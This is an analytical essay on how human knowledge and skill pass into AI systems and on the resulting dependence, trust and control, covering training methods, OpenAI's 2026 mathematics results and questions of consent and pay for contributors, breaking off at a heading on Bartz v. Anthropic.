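# Sharing Human Intelligence with Machines: Dependence, Trust and Control

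## What sharing intelligence with machines means, and the argument about it

Sharing human intelligence with machines means putting what people know and can do into computer systems, then giving those systems work that people used to do. Calculators and search engines were early examples. Artificial intelligence (AI) has since extended the practice to writing, translation, programming and research. Some writers welcome this because it frees people for other things. Others fear that people will come to depend on machines they can no longer check.

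Suppose a translator has spent twenty years translating novels and manuals from Portuguese into English, and much of her work is online. A company copied it, along with the work of thousands of other translators, to build a translation system. Her agency now runs every new text through that system and pays her to correct the result. In an ordinary sense she has shared her intelligence with a machine, but the phrase covers at least three things, which don't always occur together.

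### Knowledge, skill and authority

The company copied recorded knowledge, including her translations, her glossaries, and the notes she once posted about regional idioms. A machine can store recorded knowledge without doing anything with it. For example, a dictionary saved on a disk contains a lot of knowledge but can't translate a sentence by itself.

A translator's skill is her ability to produce a good English version of a sentence that nobody has translated before. She could not write most of this skill down, but it shows in her work, and a program that learns enough of the regularities in such work may come to do something similar.

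The agency can also give a system the authority to decide which version goes to the client. No amount of copied text can confer this authority, and the agency may grant it to a poor system or withhold it from an excellent one. A chess program has no authority over anything, although it plays better than any human. A spam filter has only modest skill but a surprising amount of authority, since it determines which emails its owner never sees.

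Authority can also exist in name only. If the agency gives the translator final approval but pays her for ten minutes a page, she will approve most of what she receives, so in practice the system will determine most of the translation.

### Transfer and delegation

The system she edits for is probably a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside a program when the program makes mistakes, so the program learns from examples instead of rules written by hand. The report also distinguishes a model from the system built around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software.

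An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes a current example. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sells agents called dots that run all the time and act without a prompt. A dot watches its user's email and calendar, browses websites on its own remote computer and, with permission, signs in to the user's accounts. OpenAI has also given dots the ability to pay for things, but not the authority to do so without the user confirming every payment.

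Transfer occurs when a machine acquires knowledge or skill derived from people. In the translator's case, this happened when the company trained its system on her pages, and her only part in it was having done the work. Delegation is giving a system a task or decision together with the authority to carry it out. Her agency did this when it changed the order of work, and neither it nor the company consulted her.

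Giving human knowledge to a machine and delegating decisions can each happen without the other. A company can train a model and never release it, and a referee who tosses a coin delegates a decision to an object that holds no human knowledge.

Both differ from more familiar practices, though not sharply. When the translator looks up a word in a dictionary, she is using a tool, because she chose the question and she judges the answer. She begins to delegate roughly when the system settles something she would otherwise have had to judge. Anthropic, another AI company, makes a similar distinction in its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its language model, Claude. It separates people who augment their work by collaborating with Claude from people who automate it by delegating to Claude.

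Publishing passes on only knowledge and leaves the reader to do the learning. Teaching is the nearest precedent for sharing intelligence with machines, because a teacher also passes on skill, and an apprentice who learns well ends up with authority too. One argument for treating a machine pupil differently is that a human pupil keeps the skill inside the profession, where other people can question, correct and learn it, whereas the agency's system belongs to a company and may be opaque even to that company. An enthusiast will answer that teaching takes years for each pupil, while a trained model can serve millions. Both are right, because a model can save years of teaching and still leave the skill harder for people to question, correct or learn.

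Sharing knowledge takes nothing from the giver at the time. Economists call knowledge a non-rival good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. The translator knew as much Portuguese after the company trained its system as she did before. She may have lost customers and income, since the system now competes with her, but any loss of ability comes later, from delegating work and falling out of practice. If she had kept translating from scratch, her skill would be intact even though her work had trained the system. A colleague whose work nobody ever copied, but who has edited machine output for five years, might have lost more skill.

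### The argument

Writers who worry about sharing intelligence with machines have tended to discuss dependence, misplaced trust and loss of control separately. Put in order, these concerns form a single argument. No one author states all of it, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole of the reconstruction below to any one writer.

1. AI systems owe much of their ability to human intellectual work.
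2. People increasingly delegate to these systems tasks that they used to do themselves.
3. Unused abilities weaken and arrangements form around the machine, so taking a task back grows costly.
4. People come to trust output that they are less able to check.
5. Whoever can neither check a task nor take it back has little control over it.

Therefore, people must set limits on delegation while they can still take the task back.

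Trust here means relying on a system without checking it each time. Control means the ability to set what a system does, notice when it goes wrong, correct it and take the task back. Premise 3 describes the growth of dependence, meaning reliance that people cannot end without serious loss.

The conclusion does not depend heavily on premise 1. If a machine had learned to translate without any human text, an agency could still delegate to it, let its translators go and become unable to check the results. Premise 1 explains why delegating is tempting. The machine's output resembles the work of competent people because it derives from their work. The premise also implies that somebody can still do the task when the transfer takes place.

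Premise 3 contains two claims, one about people and one about organisations, and either could be true without the other. The translator might keep her skill by translating poems at the weekend while her agency loses the ability to run a job without the machine. Or she might lose her skill while the agency could hire a fresh translator tomorrow. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) already offers some testimony about organisations, from interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They reported few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often meant reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. They were customers talking to their vendor, and may well have described successes more readily than failures. Still, a firm that has rebuilt its roles around a system and hired fewer people meanwhile will find it harder to go back to working without it.

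For individuals, the dispute is mostly about what happens to the effort they save. Gesnot (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought*, sets out both positions. The worry is that cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task takes, may weaken faculties that people stop exercising. The reply is that AI takes over routine work and leaves more time for creative or strategic work. Gesnot is an independent researcher, and the text is a working paper that gathers other people's findings, so it is more useful as a summary of the dispute than as evidence for either side. The reply is also compatible with premise 3. The translator may draft more slowly than she used to but edit much better, and whether she is worse off overall depends on which of those skills people will need from her.

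Premise 4 can come true in two ways. People may lose the knowledge that checking requires, or they may run out of time to check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of people running out of time. Even among the company's non-technical employees, reading everything their Claude agents produce would take half the working week, so employees have turned to building tools to monitor the agents instead. This may be sensible, but it means they read a summary of the work rather than the work itself.

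Growing trust is not a fault in itself. When OpenAI announced a billion active users, CTV News quoted it as saying, "As people gain confidence in the technology, they use it more deeply." If people gain that confidence by checking the answers and finding them good, trust is growing as it should. There is also evidence that people use these systems without much confidence in them. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) draws on a Census Bureau household survey of June 2025, in which 35% of American adults reported that their household used AI to find information. Only 14% of people trusted that information. Taken at face value, those answers cast doubt on premise 4, but they don't show how many people doubt the machine in general and still act on its answer without looking further. Those people trust it in the sense that matters here.

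Premise 5 is close to being true by definition, but the individual may not be the right person to judge control by. An airline passenger can neither check the pilot's flying nor take over the aircraft, but other people with training and legal powers check on the passenger's behalf. A large part of the question of control is whether language models have comparable oversight.

Even if all five premises are true, the "must" in the conclusion follows only if control over the task in question is worth more than what people gain by giving it up. Few people would give up much to recover long division, but many would give up a lot to keep human beings able to judge a criminal case. The argument can therefore succeed only task by task, and those who think the worry is misplaced often have a different task in mind from those who raise it.

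### How much people already delegate

Adoption figures bear only on Premise 2. OpenAI's own counts put ChatGPT at a billion weekly users in August 2026 and 1.2 billion by late September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Mediasat reported that in early December the company still gave the number as more than 1.2 billion, with over 100 million people paying. People also use ChatGPT for more things than before. A product lead at the company told Free Press Journal's sources that people first came for help with writing and code, and have since moved on to looking up people, places and products and to asking about money and health.

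The best regular data on firms' AI use comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks a sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share of employer firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The Bureau asked the same question both times.

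Comparisons outside that window are unreliable because the Census Bureau changed its question, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and then about AI in "any of its business functions", which is much broader. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, it has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reported that in the first results after that change, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% and the share answering yes fell to 24.2%. Nobody has established that the new name was the cause. Two weeks later the share answering yes was 25.0%.

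Large firms use AI more, so adoption by a quarter of firms does not mean adoption across a quarter of the economy. Willison puts the share at about 40% among firms with 250 or more employees. Estimates also vary widely depending on what is counted. TechInformed, reporting on a Federal Reserve comparison, lists three from around the end of 2025: 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted it.

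All of these figures measure use, but premise 2 is about delegation, and a weekly user may have asked for only one recipe. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI, a far higher share than the Census Bureau's. Yet the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, that 66% of users used it only to augment tasks, and that only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it.

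Those numbers suggest that people have not yet handed over most of their work. But "augment" has a broad meaning. The translator's agency could truthfully report that it uses AI to augment her work, since a person still finishes every page. A survey of firms would not show that the machine now writes every first draft, or that she no longer uses the part of her skill that drafting exercised.

Researchers have found more caution when they have asked directly about authority. In a November 2026 study of large American companies, PYMNTS found that 89% use AI agents, but only 20% would let an agent complete tasks with approval or act independently, and 78% would confine agents to reading company directories. So the evidence for premise 2 is strong if "delegate" means using a system for part of a task, but much weaker if it means giving the system the power to act.

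Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. They suggest that the company could be a leading indicator for the wider economy. That is possible, but a company that makes the agents has more reason to use them, and more people who understand them, than almost any other.

The figures closest to the wording of premise 2 are about habits. Mynavi News' *過去1年間でAIの雇用への影響が深刻化* (2026), a Japanese report, covers a survey of 1,287 business leaders in nine countries by BSI, the British standards body. It found that 57% now turn first to AI when they would once have asked a colleague, and 41% admit that they try less hard because they can fall back on it. It also found that 49% worry that junior staff who consult AI instead of their managers are failing to pick up the skills they need. These are self-reports,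 and people are poor judges of their own effort. Still, the results suggest that the first thing managers delegate to AI may be the small questions they used to ask colleagues, which no adoption survey counts as tasks.

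## How human knowledge and skill get into a machine

Premise 1 of the argument is that AI systems owe much of their ability to human intellectual work. Whether that is true depends on how the systems acquired the ability. Engineers have asked specialists what they know, had machines copy what people write, and collected people's opinions of what the machines produced. More recently, they have let machines practise on tasks that a computer can mark, and it is less clear that ability gained this way comes from people at all.

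### Asking the specialists

An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's rules to new cases. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes PUFF, an expert system that Feigenbaum's group at Stanford University built with a medical centre in San Francisco to diagnose lung disorders. An instrument measured the flow and volume of air as the patient breathed through a tube, and PUFF applied 55 "if ... then" rules to the measurements. One rule treated the combination of at least mild airway obstruction, at least a mild diffusion defect, and two measures of lung volume above set thresholds as "strongly suggestive evidence" of emphysema, with a weight of 0.9.

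Feigenbaum's engineers got these rules, which no textbook contained, from one lung specialist by working through a hundred cases. They wrote down a rule, ran it on further cases, and showed the specialist the wrong diagnoses it produced, which the specialist sometimes found surprising and sometimes frustrating. This took less than 50 hours of contact with the specialist. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with expert diagnoses about 90 to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on whether a diagnosis one degree of severity off counted as agreement. This agreement rate measures how well the program reproduced the expert's judgement, not how often the expert was right.

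A doctor who doubted a diagnosis from the expert system PUFF could look up the rule behind it. In this way, expert systems preserved more of the reasons for a judgement than most later systems did, but they didn't preserve every reason. PUFF's emphysema rule, for example, lists the signs of the disease but doesn't explain why they are signs of it.

PUFF worked, but interviewing stalled as a general method, partly because it took so much of the specialist's time. Each rule took nearly an hour, and the rules covered one family of tests in one laboratory. Feigenbaum had also concluded that a program's power comes mostly from specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its method of inference, which meant that every new ability required more interviews. The textbook chapter *Learning Linear Causal Models* refers to Feigenbaum when it calls these difficulties the "knowledge bottleneck", and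 adds that for many tasks there is no human expert to interview. By the middle of the 1980s, expectations well exceeded results. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, compared expectations with results in actual projects and proposed guidelines for choosing problems that suited the method.

Specialists also can't say everything they know. Feigenbaum wrote of the expert, "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." The philosopher Michael Polanyi had developed a theory from this observation a decade earlier. He called such knowledge tacit, meaning that a person has it and uses it but cannot state it. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, points out that we can pick a familiar face out of a million without being able to say how. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance.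 Few cyclists know this formula, and memorizing it would not keep them upright.

People do teach these skills, but Polanyi argues that teachers can't tell students how to perform them. Medical students struggle for weeks with X-rays of lungs before they see what their teachers see. They have to discover how by their own effort, and afterwards they can't tell anyone either. Polanyi also cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when they saw those syllables, but they could not identify the syllables when questioned.

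Feigenbaum was more hopeful than Polanyi. He thought that a persistent outsider could uncover much of an expert's private knowledge by going through enough specific cases, and PUFF suggests that he was partly right. But someone had to tell PUFF whether a patient's cough was mild or severe, and no rule settled that, so they had to listen to the patient and decide. This is close to what Polanyi meant when he wrote that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", since even a written rule needs someone who can tell when it applies.

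Polanyi's argument counts against telling a machine how to do something, but not against letting it learn from examples, as his own medical students did. It is unclear whether he would have called the result knowledge.

### Predicting the next word

Language models learn from examples on an enormous scale, and the basic exercise is simple. The training program takes a passage that somebody wrote and hides what comes next. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of being the hidden one. (Strictly, the units are often pieces of words.) The program then reveals the word and calculates a penalty, which engineers call the loss:

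loss = −log p

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next, and the logarithm is natural. Suppose the passage is "She overslept and missed the", and the next word is "train". If the model gave "train" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. The program then slightly adjusts the connections inside the model in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and moves on to the next word.

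A model can learn a great deal this way, because predicting text well requires more than grammar. It can't reliably predict the English half of the translator's glossary without picking up some Portuguese, or the last line of a calculation without picking up some arithmetic. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as an imperfect representation of language that still contains a surprising amount of information about its patterns. Once people have written enough down for other purposes, engineers don't have to interview anyone to get this information, which mostly removes the bottleneck that held up expert systems.

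The loss measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, however, regardless of whether it is true, and people write falsehoods. Suppose that in a set of careless web pages, "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Sydney" seven times out of ten and with "Canberra" three times. A model that gives Sydney a probability of 0.7 and Canberra 0.3 will have an average loss of 0.61 on those pages. A model that gives Sydney 0.1 and Canberra, the correct answer, 0.9 will have an average loss of 1.64. Training reduces the loss, so it would push the second model towards the error. In practice the surrounding text helps, since a model can learn that atlases and holiday blogs continue the sentence differently, and later training can correct some mistakes.

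The model also misses whatever nobody recorded. The translator's published page contains her final version of a sentence, but not the three versions she deleted or the telephone call in which the author explained a joke. Where she did write down her reasons, for example in a translator's note, the model is trained to predict that text too. It may become good at producing translators' notes, which is useful, but a convincing note about a choice may not describe how the model made it.

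### Demonstrations, preferences and copies

A model with only this training continues texts. If someone types in a question, it may well add more questions, as though completing an exam paper. Companies therefore pay people, some of them specialists, to write good answers to sample requests. They then train the model further on these demonstrations, teaching it to predict the answers word by word with the same loss as before.

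Learning from demonstrations is closer to apprenticeship. Besides facts, the model learns how a competent person responds, including what she puts first and what she leaves out, but usually not why she leaves it out. If a translator drops a pun because the readers will be engineers, the demonstration doesn't include that reason, and a model could just as easily learn that good translators drop puns. Demonstrations may also teach a model to express more confidence than its knowledge justifies. A chemist who writes down a boiling point has looked it up or remembers it, but a model that has no information about the compound can still learn from her example to answer such questions with a definite number.

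Good demonstrations are expensive, and people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. Companies make use of this by collecting preferences. The model produces two answers to the same request, A and B, and a person chooses the better one. Engineers then train a second program, usually called a reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

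P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

If the two answers have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers A to B is 0.5. It rises to about 0.73 if A scores one point more than B, and to about 0.95 if A scores three points more. Only the difference between the scores affects the probability. The engineers adjust the scores until they fit the choices people made, then adjust the language model so that it produces answers with higher scores. Farrell and colleagues estimate that tens of thousands of people supply such ratings.

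By choosing between answers, raters pass on a kind of taste without having to put it into words, which Polanyi would have recognised as an advantage. But a choice between A and B records very little of the judgement behind it. One rater may prefer A because B mistranslates an idiom, another because A is shorter, and a third because A flatters him. All three produce the same entry in the data. A score difference of one might mean that everybody slightly prefers A, or that about three-quarters of the raters strongly prefer it while the rest strongly dislike it. Raters also tend to like answers that agree with them, which is one reason agreement between a user and a machine is weak evidence that either is right.

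In distillation, one model learns from the output of another. A company has a large model, the teacher, answer many requests, then trains a smaller model, the student, on the answers. The student can learn more from each example if the company can see the teacher's probabilities as well as its words. For the word after "missed the", the teacher might give "train" a probability of 0.6, "bus" 0.3 and "ferry" 0.05. The student can then learn that "bus" is half as likely as "train", which it couldn't learn from a single sentence about a train.

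A student can acquire much of its teacher's ability in this way, along with many of its mistakes. The translator's pages may have shaped the teacher and, through it, the student, even though the student's training data contains none of them. (Whether anyone needed her consent to train either model is a separate question.) It would be very hard to find out where the student got an odd translation of a Portuguese idiom. Distillation does not count against premise 1, since what the teacher passes on came largely from people, but it does make the human contribution much harder to trace.

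### Learning without human examples

Premise 1 would be plainly true if all machine ability came by these routes. The best-known evidence against it comes from the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves in a large collection of games between strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. In 2017 DeepMind published a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It started with the rules and random moves, and learned only by playing itself. After three days of training, it won all hundred games it played against the version that had beaten Lee.

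Human games gave AlphaGo a head start that turned out to be unnecessary, since AlphaGo Zero learned without studying any and was no weaker. People still supplied the rules of Go, the design of the program and the goal of winning, but they did not supply the skill of playing, which had taken human players many centuries to build up.

Go is unusual in that a computer can play a game to the end and count who won. A computer has no comparable way to judge which of two translations of a novel is better, so a translation program can't become good simply by playing against itself. But some intellectual tasks are closer to Go. A computer can see whether a program passes its tests, and it can check the answers to many mathematical problems against the correct ones. For such tasks companies use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker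 marks each attempt, and the training makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. Nobody has to show the model those steps, so it can learn methods that appear in none of its examples.

A model trained by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has to succeed occasionally. One success in a thousand attempts is enough to give it something to reinforce, but if it never solves a problem, a checker that only marks answers right or wrong gives it nothing to learn from. A language model's ability to succeed now and then comes largely from human text. This kind of training therefore builds on what the model learned from people, even when it goes beyond that, and so resembles the first AlphaGo more than AlphaGo Zero.

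OpenAI gave this kind of training much of the credit when it announced in July 2025 that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the model solved five of the six problems, and its developers attributed this to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing time for each answer. Former medallists graded the solutions, but outsiders had no way to test the company's explanation of the model's ability.

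### The mathematics results of 2026

Research problems are a better test than Olympiad problems, which have known solutions, because a model can't have copied an answer that nobody had found. But it takes some care to establish that nobody had found one. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that he marked a problem "open" when he personally knew of no solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had found published work that he had missed, which was useful, but the model was passing on human knowledge.

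The claims of the following year are much harder to explain that way. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results on problems that had been unsolved for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with complete proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, all from an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so the great majority led to no published result. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of the company's ChatGPT Pro service. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* adds that nearly every result came from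 a single agent answering a single prompt.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 math manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Accounts differ on who caught the errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

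The second Infobae article, from late November, says that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean. For the rest, readers must rely on OpenAI or work through the arguments themselves. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant and found one that had been through Lean. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the results as confirmed by a new advisory group of mathematicians. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, however, says only that OpenAI consulted the group about how to release them.

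Lean rigorously checks that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the manuscript claims. Lean does not show whether the idea was new or where it came from, and a correct proof does not show how much help the model had. Sutherland told reporters that claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt should count as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the result.

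The evidence is substantial but incomplete. Hundreds of the manuscripts may need further work, and some will probably prove wrong. But unless many of the formal proofs are misstated or the solutions had already been published, the model did things that were not in its human examples.

Both the origin and the value of an earlier result from the same model are disputed. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Human mathematicians were already close to an answer. Two of them, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. If they are right, the proof owes more to recent human work than OpenAI acknowledged. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians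 believed the 166-page proof to be technically correct but could learn very little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who thought it might help the field after serious rewriting.

When people train a model on their judgements, the model tends to receive their conclusions without their reasons. Here the loss occurred in the other direction. The machine gave people a conclusion with every reason written out, but in a form that specialists could barely use.

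### Other people's knowledge, or abilities of its own

Farrell and colleagues, writing in *Science* in March 2025, argue that large models are a cultural and social technology rather than intelligent agents in the making. They say the models, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, let people use what other people have accumulated. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. The machine connects them much as a price connects a buyer to producers she will never meet. One of the four, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, is blunter on his own website, where he calls language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval" (Shalizi, 2025).

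They argue partly from their view that an intelligent agent perceives a changing world, builds new models of it, revises them as evidence comes in, and sets itself new goals. They don't think large models do these things. They accept that an artificial system might one day do them, but think that more data and computing power won't enable the present kind of model to do so.

This account describes next-word prediction and human feedback very well. It explains the GPT-5 episode exactly, and it usefully corrects the habit of talking about a chatbot as though it had thought everything up by itself. It has more trouble explaining the mathematics. A library catalogue does not return proofs that are in none of the library's books, so if the October results largely hold up, "information retrieval" is too weak a description of what produced them.

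Farrell and colleagues could give a better reply than Shalizi's phrase suggests. They never claimed that these technologies only repeat what people put in. A market price contains information that no single trader had, but people don't credit the market with a mathematician's abilities. A model might similarly combine techniques from a thousand papers into a proof that none of their authors saw. This reply has some force, but it concedes that the model might do what human mathematicians do when they prove most of their theorems, which is combine known techniques. We don't usually attribute the mathematicians' abilities to the papers they draw on.

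Two developments bear on their description of an agent. The first is reinforcement learning, which changes a model's output according to whether its attempts worked, and not only according to what people wrote. This is a limited form of correction by evidence, so the statement that these models "simply sample and generate text and images" is less apt than it was. The second is that a model may have set its own goals. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions the model answered, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. They suspected that the model had posed the problems itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. If people chose the questions, an important part of the work remained human, but if the model chose them, the distinction between a technology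 and an agent is weaker, at least within mathematics.

The two views are less opposed than their supporters suggest. A model can get nearly all of its starting material from people and still do things that none of them could, as children fairly often do.

### What the argument loses

Premise 1 is therefore true of language models in general, although it explains less of their ability than it did a few years ago. It is false of AlphaGo Zero's skill at Go. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, the premise describes the origin of a model's ability better than its current extent. In translation, teaching or legal advice, where no such check is available, a model's ability still comes mostly from people's writings and judgements.

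This does not affect premises 3 to 5, because people can become just as dependent on a machine that taught itself. It does weaken a belief that often accompanies the argument and sometimes replaces it, that the machine is like us because it learned from us, and can therefore be judged as we would judge a colleague. That belief depends on premise 1 and on a good deal more. When a human translator writes a fluent, idiomatic sentence, that is some evidence that she understood the original, because in people the two abilities usually develop together. A model may learn fluency from her translations without learning her habit of calling the author when a sentence makes no sense. Human origin explains why the model's output looks familiar, but does not guarantee that its errors will be familiar too. There is even less reason to expect familiar errors when the model gained its ability by practising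 against a checker.

The exceptions to premise 1 make the worry worse in one respect. People can in principle take back a task whose skill came from them, but if a model proves a theorem by a route that no mathematician can follow, there may be nobody who can take it back. Mathematicians can at least use Lean to check that the theorem holds even when they don't see why, whereas a translator's client has no comparable way to check a translation.

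## Who gives, who owns, and whether an artificial recipient matters

"Sharing" is a generous word for how a company used the translator's pages to train its system. When neighbours share a garden, both have agreed to it, both can use the garden, and both take it for granted that a neighbour is someone they can share with. The translator did not agree to the training, the company owns the system, and what learned from her is a program.

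Wikipedia comes much closer to sharing in the ordinary sense. Its editors contribute voluntarily, under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt their text. But AI companies have also trained models on that text, so editors who meant to contribute to an encyclopedia have probably also contributed to machines they didn't have in mind.

### Whether anyone agreed

Hardly any of the people whose writing went into language models agreed to that use, and those who wrote before such models existed could not have. Many authors feel that this wronged them even if they lost nothing by it. In their view, publishing a page invites people to read it but doesn't allow a company to do anything it likes with it. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum similarly argues that people give personal information with the expectations of a particular setting, and that moving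 it to a different setting can be wrong even if it was never secret. The translator posted her notes on regional idioms for colleagues who posted theirs, but the company that took all of these notes posted none of its own.

However, people have always been free to learn from published work. The translator learned good English from hundreds of novelists without asking any of them. Copyright protects an author's words, but not the facts, ideas or style a reader learns from them. In June 2025, two federal judges in California issued rulings two days apart that disagreed about how far this defence covers machines. William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces competitors. Vince Chhabria, in a similar case against Meta, thought the comparison was badly wrong, because one person can use a language model to produce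 countless competing works in a fraction of the time.

Chhabria has a point about harm to the market, but that is a separate issue from consent. On consent, the defence mostly succeeds. Reviewers, parodists and historians use published work in ways its authors might have refused, and letting authors forbid this would be worse for nearly everyone, including authors. The complaint about consent is much stronger where the original permission was limited, as with private messages, pages whose owners had disallowed automated access, and books that nobody was offering for free.

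Asking every rights holder for permission would also be impractical, so the European Union requires them to object instead. Under a 2019 directive, companies may copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, even for commercial purposes, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. For work published online, the reservation should be machine-readable. This system suits publishers with lawyers better than individual translators who put their work online. It also does little about work that models have already been trained on, since the only sure way to remove an author's influence is to retrain the model without her work.

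The rights holder may not be the author, either. In 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, sold Microsoft access to its content for an initial $10 million. Some scholars who wrote that content complained that nobody had told them about the deal.

### What contributors are owed

An author who doesn't mind whether anyone asks permission may still want a share of the money. The argument from fair return is that whoever profits from other people's work owes them part of the profit, even if those people would gladly have agreed to its use.

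AI companies can reply that no single contribution makes a measurable difference. In the case before Chhabria, Meta argued that one more book changed its model's performance by less than 0.06%, which it called no different from noise. The agency's system would presumably translate just as well if it had been trained without the translator's pages.

Meta may well be right about the single book, but less follows from this than it seems. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a crowd of people who each pour a pint of water into a cart, which is driven to as many wounded men in a desert. Each pint gives each man perhaps one extra drop, but it would be absurd to conclude that the donors did nothing for the men.

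A small calculation shows how far apart the value of one contribution and the value of all of them can be. Suppose that a model's value V grows with the logarithm of the number of books n it has learned from, so that doubling a large library always adds about the same amount:

V(n) = c × ln(1 + n)

Here c is a constant. With 500,000 books, the value is about 13.1c, and the last book adds only c/500,000. If the company paid every author what the last book added, it would pay c in total, or about 8% of the value. But if the authors could withhold all their books together, they could reduce the value to zero. Neither side would have a model without the other, so the authors could reasonably ask for half the value. The formula is only an illustration, since real models learn from much besides books. Still, it suggests that Meta's point is about the weak bargaining position of an author who negotiates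 alone, and does not show that authors as a group are owed nothing.

Deciding how to divide whatever contributors are owed is harder. Paying by the word would reward padding, and paying by influence on the model would require measuring that influence, which nobody can yet do reliably. Many contributors are also dead or anonymous. Some already benefit by using the systems at low cost. A manager who once posted a few restaurant reviews and now saves an hour a day has done much better out of the exchange than the translator, whose fees have fallen.

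### Bartz v. Anthropic

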